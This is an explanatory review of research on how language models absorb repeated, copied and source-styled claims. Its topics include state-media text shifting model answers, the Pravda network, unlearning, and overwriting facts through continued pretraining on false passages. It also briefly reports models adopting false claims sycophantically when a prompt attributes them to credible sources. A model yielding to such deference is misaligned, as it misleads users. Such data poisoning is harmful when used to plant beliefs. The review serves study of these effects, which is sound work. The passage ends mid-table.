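A model's handling of misconceptions can change repeatedly during a single pretraining run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3 models from many points in pretraining. Each prompt began with obvious claims labelled true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). It ended with either a surprising truth, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" for the final claim.

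Accuracy rose and fell as checkpoints switched back and forth between answers that depended on whether a claim was true and answers that depended on how true it sounded. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tasks in which a superficial pattern competes with the right answer. In one, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the final sum broke the sequence. The model with 32 billion weights got 81% of the final sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

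Ordinary measurement noise doesn't explain the swings. The same checkpoints had stable scores on common tests of knowledge, arithmetic and text classification, and one further training step had almost no effect on the probabilities. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings on the sums with sequential answers but didn't remove them. Larger models followed the superficial pattern less often, but on harder tasks they still switched.

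The developers had shuffled the training data at random, so the balance of true and false claims must have stayed nearly the same between neighbouring checkpoints. The overall frequency of a misconception therefore can't explain a sudden change of answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that different ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one wins. By choosing the data for further pretraining, they could make a model consistently follow the number sequence or consistently do the sums. They didn't try this with the true and false claims.

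The obvious claims at the start of the prompt fit two rules equally well, "label what is true" and "label what sounds true". A checkpoint that calls frogs reptiles may still answer correctly when asked directly what kind of animal a frog is. The switches are strong evidence that a model is unstable in how it uses what it has learned, but weaker evidence that it repeatedly learns and forgets the facts.

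### Style and source as cues

Frequency matching applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can resemble some of a model's sources more than others. Suppose that 60% of the passages on a topic come from forums, where 90% say A, and 40% come from reference works, where 15% say A. Overall, A has a share of

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$$

A model that recognises the style should give A a probability of 0.9 after a prompt that reads like a forum post and 0.15 after one that reads like an encyclopedia. With greedy decoding, it would always answer A in the first case and B in the second. It would follow the 60% majority only if the prompt gave no hint of the source.

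In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group together sources that tend to be truthful. They call such a group a persona. If a model has learned that certain newspapers and health agencies write alike and agree with one another, it can treat them as reliable on a topic that only some of them cover in its training data.

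One experiment trained a language model on invented arithmetic. Each of four operations had a true and a false meaning, and each equation was labelled with the name of the "agent" that had produced it. In one corpus, two agents were usually right about all four operations and a third was usually wrong. The model also saw new agents use three of the operations. If a new agent had been right about those three, the model tended to predict right answers for it on the fourth. In a second corpus, different agents were right about different operations, so an agent that was right about one was not reliably right about the others. Trained on that corpus, the model predicted mostly wrong answers for the most truthful new agent.

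Probes could recover both the true result (92 to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79 to 96%) from the model's internal state just before the answer, whichever agent the equation named. This suggests that the model computed both answers and used the agent's name to choose between them. However, the model was tiny, and the names identified exactly who was writing, which ordinary text often doesn't do.

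The evidence from a real model is less clear. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on correct answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning made the model adopt a truthful persona. But the model could also have learned to answer with a denial, which is often right on this benchmark. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error.

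Better evidence that style matters comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, who fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, with different birth dates, universities and employers. The researchers then checked which version the model found more probable in short, plain sentences:

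| Styles compared | Facts for which the model preferred the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Both versions were equally common, so how often each appeared can't explain these preferences. The model favoured the newspaper version even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the preference can't be explained simply by a match in style between the training and test text. Within one family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media increased with model size. As in Krestnikov's experiments, the percentages show how often one version received a higher probability than the other, but not how much higher.

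Li and colleagues suspected that pretraining had taught the model which styles usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed some biographies to invented newspapers, split into groups A and B. For one set of people, additional biographies with no named source mostly agreed with group A. Other people had only two biographies, one from group A and a conflicting one from group B. The model came to prefer group A's version for these people too, and its preference was stronger the more often group A had been in the majority for the first set. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

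The researchers also removed the model's preference for newspapers over novels by making both agree with the majority equally often, and reversed it by making novels agree nine times out of ten. A majority on some claims can therefore influence how a model treats other claims, by making a style or source look reliable. However, the researchers fine-tuned the model on generated biographies, and no controlled pretraining experiment has shown that models acquire their preference for formal text in the same way. Agreement with other text also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since some of that text may be copied.

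### Does the majority win on real misconceptions?

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in training documents with those of Pythia, Falcon and OLMo 3 models on eight policy issues. The skew in the pretraining data correlated strongly with the stances of most base models. This fits frequency matching, although a correlation over eight issues can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effects of their style or source.

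A misconception that is common but often corrected is a harder case. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents support various disputed medical claims in three open pretraining corpora:

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% |

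The claim that vaccines cause autism is widespread, but only a minority of the documents in each of the three corpora support it. A model that rejects the claim may be reproducing the majority view, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can reject a falsehood that most of its training documents support. Counting how often "vaccines" and "autism" appear together would overstate support for the claim, since corrections also mention both.

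Fluoride and cancer would be a better test, because supporting documents are the majority in every corpus. If models learn the majority position, a base model trained on any of these corpora should affirm the link. If style and source matter more, its answer should change with the prompt. For example, it might affirm the link in a forum post and deny it in a medical reference work. The antiperspirant claim allows a comparison between corpora, because supporting documents are a narrow majority in C4 and a minority in Dolma. But C4 contains only about 30 supporting documents, which may be too few for a small model to learn the claim. These tests should use base models, because post-training may have taught an assistant the medical consensus directly.

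## When repetition is evidence and when it is not

A claim can have most of the passages on its side and still have little evidence behind it, because the passages may all go back to one source. The worry that language models hold such claims too firmly rests on three premises:

1. Further reports support a claim only so far as they are independent of the earlier ones.
2. The training loss gives a copy as much weight as an independent report.
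3. Models don't learn enough about where text comes from to correct for this.

The point about independence follows from probability theory, and the point about copies follows from the form of the loss. Most of the uncertainty is about whether models learn to correct for copying, which is an empirical question.

### Ten reports or one

The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

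$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

Suppose ten people are each twice as likely to report a warehouse fire if there was one as if there wasn't. If the odds of a fire start out even, ten independent reports raise them to 1,024 to 1 ($2^{10}$), a probability of 99.9%. If one person posts a report and nine websites copy it automatically, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%, because the sites would have copied the post whether or not there was a fire.

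Reports of a claim are independent if someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to predict another. Even people who have never met can write reports that are not independent. Hundreds of them might each write that Sydney is the capital of Australia because they all wrongly assume that the largest city is the capital.

Many real cases fall between copying and independence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which has to combine many overlapping indicators of consciousness, borrows an example from Wittgenstein about a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would give him a little more evidence, but less than two papers with their own reporters. *Split the Labor* (2026) offers a rough discount for such cases, in the same form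 as the earlier formula for the effective number of passages in a corpus. If $n$ reports share an origin and $\rho$ is the correlation between them once the truth is known, they count as

$$\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)}$$

independent reports. For the ten fire reports, this gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Ten reports count as | Odds of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 to 1 |
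| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 2 to 1 |

The formula is exact only in the first and last rows, and the paper presents it as an untested interpolation. It still shows how quickly the evidence shrinks when sources share even a little of their error.

Copies can also carry some evidence of their own. If nine editors each check the fire report and are 10% more likely to republish it when it is true, nine decisions to republish raise the odds that it is true from 2 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. This assumes the editors decide separately and favour true stories. If they favour exciting ones, many copies may be a reason for doubt.

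### What the loss counts

The loss does not depend on how a passage came to exist. Suppose ten passages state claim A and five state a competing claim B, the two claims start at even odds, and each independent report doubles the odds of the claim it supports. If all fifteen are independent, the odds for A are $2^{10}/2^5$, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the ten are copies of one report and the five are independent, the odds are $2/2^5$, or 1 to 16, a probability of 6%. A model that matches frequencies gives A a probability of 67% in both cases.

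So frequency matching makes a model too unsure when many independent sources agree, and far too sure when most of the agreement comes from copying.

The model's 67% is correct as a prediction about text. If two-thirds of existing pages state A, about two-thirds of new pages probably will too, whatever the reason. Reading that probability as a judgement about the world is a mistake. A model trained only to predict text would not discount copies unless doing so helped it predict other text.

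### Learning which sources to trust

Knowing which sources are reliable could help a model predict other documents, since a passage from a good encyclopedia is a better guide to what they say than a passage from an anonymous forum. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn this difference from training alone.

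Researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions linking aliases to people, and on questions and answers about the aliases. A definition might state that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and a separate question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition carried one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions about the new aliases. Although nothing at this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag.

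The loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well, but it used one kind more than the other to answer questions. A test of recitation would not detect this form of trust.

When the tags carried no information about reliability, they had no effect on the model. When each tag was correct 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the good tag than on a true definition with the bad one, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definition. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights, grew with model size, and weakened with larger batches.

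This is good evidence that a model can learn to trust a source, but weak evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches this well enough to offset copying. The effect was small, the data were artificial, and every definition began with a tag, whereas web text often gives no hint of its origin. One result also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust. When asked directly which name an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

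The model learned which sources were reliable from how well they agreed with the rest of its training data. Sources that copy from one another also agree, so copying may make a source seem more reliable as well as making a claim more frequent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could gain credibility in this way.

Developers can show a model where a document came from by putting its web address before the text during pretraining. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average performance of a standard model trained on 100 billion tokens across nine tasks. Adding quality scores or broad topic and format labels brought no such gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that more detailed labels also speed up training, so the level of detail seems to matter more than the kind of label.

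*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that models may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. But in its tests, topic labels generated by another model worked about as well as web addresses. A label such as "technology leader biography" doesn't show whether the author is reliable, so some of the gain may come from grouping similar documents. These studies measured how efficiently models learn, not whether a model holds a claim less firmly when it comes from a poor source.

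A model can also keep trusting a source after the reasons for that trust are gone. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small networks on prediction problems that came with a description of the answer, which was right 90%, 99% or 100% of the time. The networks gave the description close to the ideal weight for the reliability they had trained on. They kept using that weight when the researchers changed the reliability, because nothing in the description showed the change. A language model could likewise keep trusting a respected news site after it was sold to a content farm.

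### Sources and copies in a prompt

Prompts offer an easier test, since they can name the source outright. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The researchers then set a government agency against social media in three ways:

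| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

A second user may provide independent evidence, while a second table from the same user adds none. Yet repeating the table reversed the models' preference for the government agency even when no new source supported it, and naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. In one small Gemma model, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the repetition effect by up to 79%.

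Models respond to signs of credibility, but they are much worse at giving sources the right weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopt a false claim far more often when the prompt attributes it to an apparently credible outside source than when it is the user's own belief. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), raising a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90% raised the rate at which a Gemma model followed its wrong answers from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that a Gemma and a Qwen model shifted towards a source's answer even when the prompt stated that the source was right 0% of the time, which is a reason to avoid that answer.

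Greater capability may not fix this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models were better at accepting true claims and resisting false ones, but no better at weighing sources by their reliability. The models' ratings of sources correlated moderately with reference ratings (0.41), but how much a claim influenced them had almost no correlation with the source's actual reliability (0.09).

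*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they already treat it as plausible, so they may adopt a copied misconception even when its source gives little reason to believe it.

In all of these experiments, the model reads the text while answering. Its weights don't change, and every source is in its context at once. In pretraining, copies may appear billions of tokens apart, which should make their common origin harder to recognise.

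### The illusory truth effect in people

People also treat repetition as evidence when it isn't. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each statement was. Some statements appeared once and others up to 9 times in one experiment, or up to 27 times in another. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6:

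| Earlier exposures | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together raised it by another 0.61. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments, and differences beyond 9 exposures were not statistically significant. The final analyses included only 51 and 57 people, and the statements were all true, though few participants would have known that. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) reports an experiment and a simulation in which repetition raised belief at every level of plausibility.

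Treating familiarity as a sign of truth is sensible when most of what people hear is true and comes from several sources. It fails when a single experimenter or advertiser shows them the same sentence 27 times.

The analogy with language models holds best for the shape of the curve. Recitation and recall in models also rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, and in both cases copies that carry no evidence have an effect. The causes differ, though, because in a model each further copy leaves less for training to correct. After 27 exposures, the average participant still rated the statements a little below 5 out of 6, whereas a model trained on only one answer to a question can approach certainty.

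Hassan and Barber review research in which repetition increased people's belief in a claim even when the experimenter warned them that the source was unreliable. But repetition can also make people suspicious. In a study by Koch and Zerback, readers of a newspaper interview that repeated one claim up to seven times began to suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief in the claim. The training loss gives a model no comparable incentive to discount repeated claims.

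Tests of the illusory truth effect in language models have used repetition within a prompt. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that repetition raised ratings of truth, but not of interest, sentiment or importance, in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model no longer in use. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test with four newer models, which read five simulated social media feeds with one post in common. Repetition raised a Gemma model's ratings of truth in particular and a Qwen model's ratings of everything. A Llama model rated repeated posts as slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. The effect of repetition in prompts therefore varies by model. These tests left the weights fixed, so they can't establish what repetition does in training.

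### State-coordinated media

Copying is hardest to recognise when the copies look like separate sources. In China, the central government can send a script to newspapers across the country, and each prints it under its own name. Censors also remove articles that would contradict it. A corpus built from the remaining articles has many apparently independent sources supporting the script and few contradicting it, but these counts are weak evidence of what happened.

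Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the effect of state media text in six studies published in *Nature*. They took about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages, for documents that shared five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

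Most of the matching documents shared only certain sections with a state-coordinated article and few were full reprints, which helps explain why the corpus's developers had not removed them as duplicates. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cut-off for a match and looked for copying, either between the two documents or from a common source. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a model that had learned to give less weight to official sites could not use the source as a cue for most of this text.

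This also happens in Russia. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimated how often Russian outlets use a quotation because state media used it first. For Radio Echo Moscow, which the study treats as independent of the state, the estimate was about a quarter of the quotations it published after state media had.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on such material. They collected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated articles, and prompted the models with the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This means the models had very probably trained on the articles or on copies of them.

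The third study tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on general web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted news had a weaker effect, and general web text a weaker one still. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

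The 80% is the share of comparisons that the retrained model won, so it doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became. The new text also came at the end of pretraining, when it has the most influence, and the researchers don't know how closely their set-up resembles commercial training. The experiment varied which articles the model read but not whether they were independent, so scripted articles may have had more effect because they praised the government more, rather than because they repeated one another. A direct test would compare thousands of articles from one script with equally favourable articles written independently.

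Some evidence suggests that consistent wording matters. Krestnikov's models gained no preference for correct solutions when the errors followed a consistent rule. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that the wording of a claim can mislead a model separately from any figure in it. They trained models on misleading posts that inflated the number of people arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Even when the text gave the number as 24 instead, the misleading wording led models to state that police had arrested people for arson.

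They also found that a false answer a model gives when asked directly may have little effect on its choices in other tasks. In a separate test at a dose of 1,000, eight models answered 96 to 100% of direct questions about a capital city falsely. In a game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 2 to 14 percentage points. A change in how a model describes a government may likewise be a poor guide to the advice it gives.

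### From one model to commercial chatbots

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. If state media shape a model's Chinese text more than its English text, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the OpenAI models' answers, including its own, and Claude Opus judge those of the Anthropic models. On the questions about China, these judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 84% of the time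 for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The lower a country scored for press freedom, the more answers to prompts in its own language tended to favour its government, compared with answers to prompts in English. The result held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, except for one model in the Chinese comparison.

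The Llama experiment shows that training on state-coordinated text can cause more favourable answers. The language comparisons show that commercial models answer differently depending on the language of the prompt, but they don't show why. Text by ordinary Chinese writers might also be more favourable to China than English text is, even when the state has not scripted it. The comparison of countries is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six studies together. That inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect in commercial models remains unknown.

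Regulation, rather than training data, could explain some of the political answers Chinese models give. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Regulation alone could produce that result. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, which makes the effects of these factors hard to separate.

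The researchers have since rerun the memorisation test and the language comparisons on newer models. The newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases, and all of them still favoured China more in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was -0.89. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same relationship for GPT-5.5 alone. The pattern evidently isn't limited to older models, but the new results are correlational, so the evidence about cause still comes from the original studies.

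### The Pravda network: training or search

A chatbot that can search the web may repeat a claim because it learned the claim in training or because it just found it in a search. This distinction is central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish large numbers of pro-Russian articles in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network was influencing AI models by flooding the web.

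Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged that account in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed most of these references to gaps in coverage, meaning narrow topics on which a search finds little besides those sites.

The two audits used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot found the article by searching, but it doesn't rule out that the model had also trained on copies. Researchers could distinguish the effects of search and training by asking the same questions with search switched off, and by testing whether the model can complete distinctive phrases from the articles, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese media. A developer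 can block a site from search results within a day, but that doesn't remove a claim from the model's weights if the model has learned it from thousands of copies.

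## How hard a repeated claim is to change

People can try to change a model's answer about a claim it has learned by putting contrary text in the prompt, training the model to forget the claim, or training it on text that gives a different answer. Contrary prompts and training to forget work less well on frequent claims than on rare ones. There is little evidence that frequency also makes training on a different answer less effective. In one case, training on about 12 million tokens of mostly false text about 52 facts led a model to name Marseille as the capital of France.

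### Contrary text in the prompt

Researchers test how a model handles contrary text by taking a question with a supporting document, replacing the answer in the document with another name, and checking which name the model gives. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) varied how well known the replacement was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models gave the replacement name more often when it belonged to a well-known person, and the original answer or an unrelated one more often when it belonged to an obscure person. The pattern was much weaker on questions less similar to the training data. Popularity can therefore make a model more likely to give the contrary answer, as well as the original one.

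Other studies vary the popularity of the question's subject. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) measured how often models gave the answer they had learned in training when the prompt contradicted it. For GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the rate was nearly 80% on the most popular subjects, almost double the rate on the least popular. Gottesman and colleagues found the same tendency in their models using counts from the actual training text.

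Some of this difference may be due to recall. If a model never learned an obscure fact, a false version in the prompt doesn't contradict anything it learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) therefore also tested models on its questions without any conflicting text. Small models could rarely name a book's author or a company's founder, but they preferred the right answer to a random alternative at least half the time. The paper takes this as a sign of hidden knowledge, although guessing between two options would also be right half the time. A fair comparison of frequent and rare facts would use only facts that the model gets right without conflicting text.

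Training data can also mention a subject often without being consistent about it. For example, they mention the British prime minister very often but give several names for the office-holder. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict and measures it by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies from one sample to the next. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats exposure and consistency as separate reasons a model resists a prompt. It measures exposure by page views and consistency by how rarely people edit the subject's Wikidata entry, and concludes that the kind of fact determines which matters more.

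*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* points out that a model should follow a false document if the user asks what the document says, but ignore it if the user asks what the model knows. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which models given evidence both for and against a learned answer tended to keep that answer. The experimenters called this confirmation bias, but under Bayes' rule, evenly balanced new evidence should also leave an earlier view unchanged.

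### Erasing a frequent fact

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as someone's phone number, and leave the rest intact. The training program usually minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at producing the unwanted answers, the second falls as it gets better at other text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the first term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed.

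Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. They trained models with 20 million to 210 million weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people. A sixth of those people had ten times as many biographies as the rest, with the same facts reworded. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the models also trained on questions about half of the people. The models then scored about 80% on questions about the other half, whether those people had many biographies or few.

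The researchers next made the models unlearn answers about either the frequent people or the rare ones. After unlearning employers, the smallest model scored below 20% on the targeted questions for both groups. But it could still often name the employer when completing a biography, and it scored about 20 points higher on this task for the frequent people. Question answering alone would not have revealed this difference. Larger models retained more biographical knowledge after they stopped answering the questions.

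A third method trained the models to answer "I don't know". It stopped them from answering the questions, but they still completed the biographies almost perfectly for both groups. The unlearning data contained only questions and answers, so training could succeed by stopping the models from giving a fact in response to a question, without removing the fact. Jang and colleagues likewise found in their experiment on capitals that a model can store a fact but fail to produce it for one form of request.

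Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on real facts with a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. They counted how often each country and its capital, or each book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. The typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. Rare facts were again easier to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, it kept at least 99% of its original score when asked whether that answer was true or false.

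Real facts that differ a hundredfold in frequency also differ in other ways. Paris, for example, comes up in text about French history, politics and transport, so a model can associate the name with many other facts. The biography experiment avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that frequency itself makes a fact harder to erase, although it tested only small models and a tenfold difference in frequency.

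### Old copies and newer text

A claim can also persist in a model after it stops being true, because the training corpus contains more old text than new. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They found which month's versions each model predicted best and called that month the model's effective cutoff.

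The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the seven-billion-weight model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for text resembling the articles, more than 80% of the matching documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where even a recent snapshot contains pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier. The training data for the FalconRW model excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained many such copies.

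Deliberately repeating a newer version could counteract the old copies. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and Pythia predicted text from that month best. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies had an older effective cutoff. Larger models in the Pythia and LLaMA families had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones, so increasing model size didn't shift predictions toward the latest version.

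For *New York Times* articles, which mostly exist in only one version, the models' effective cutoffs matched the dates their data ended. This supports the view that competing versions cause the lag. When old versions outnumber new ones, frequency matching is enough to explain the lag, even if the model doesn't resist new text. However, the study measured how well models predict whole passages, so it doesn't show how often they state outdated facts.

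### Overwriting facts with further training

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how much contrary text it takes to overturn an established fact. They chose 52 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that gold has atomic number 79, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer. They then continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on passages about these facts, in styles ranging from social media posts to academic prose. The false share of the passages determined how often the models answered falsely:

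| False share of the new passages | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 9% |
| 50% | 27 to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure as over 55% for the range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support it only from 90% upwards. Typically, 25 to 35% of answers matched neither the right answer nor the chosen wrong one. Excluding these unclear answers, the share of false answers roughly matches the share of false passages in the new text. With 10% false passages, for example, the three-billion-weight model gave 8% false answers and 64% correct ones, so about one in nine of the clear answers was false.

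The models' original pretraining therefore seems to have offered little protection, but the new training was extremely concentrated. It ran for roughly 12,000 steps of about 1,000 tokens each, all about the same 52 facts, or more than 200,000 tokens per fact. When a developer updates a model, the training data would normally contain far more unrelated text alongside any false passages.

A model often preferred the right answer for a long stretch of training, then switched to the wrong one within a few checkpoints. Churina and colleagues suggest that the false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold. A gradual change could also look abrupt, because their main measure records only which answer is more probable. If the wrong answer's probability rises steadily from 10% to 90%, the recorded preference still changes all at once.

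#### Did frequent facts shift more?

*Layer of Truth* also states that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. If so, frequency would not protect a fact against further training and might make it more vulnerable. But Churina and colleagues didn't count how often the facts appeared in pretraining data. Their supporting table lists the most and least stable questions by number only, and the rest of the paper identifies just two of them. The question about what hockey players hit (a puck) was among the least stable in seven of nine set-ups, while the one about the fastest animal (the cheetah) was among the most stable in all nine. Both facts are common knowledge, so the claim about frequency remains untested.

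A simplified calculation suggests why frequency could matter much more for erasing a fact than for overwriting it. Suppose a model chooses between a right answer with probability $p$ and one wrong answer. Gradient ascent reduces the log odds of the right answer at a rate proportional to $1-p$, which is tiny when the model is confident. Training on the wrong answer reduces them at a rate proportional to $p$, which is close to its maximum when the model is confident. If $z_0 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ at the start, the training needed to reach even odds is

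$$T_{\text{erase}} = z_0 + e^{z_0} - 1, \qquad T_{\text{overwrite}} = z_0 + 1 - e^{-z_0}$$

in the same arbitrary units:

| Starting probability | Training to erase | Training to overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
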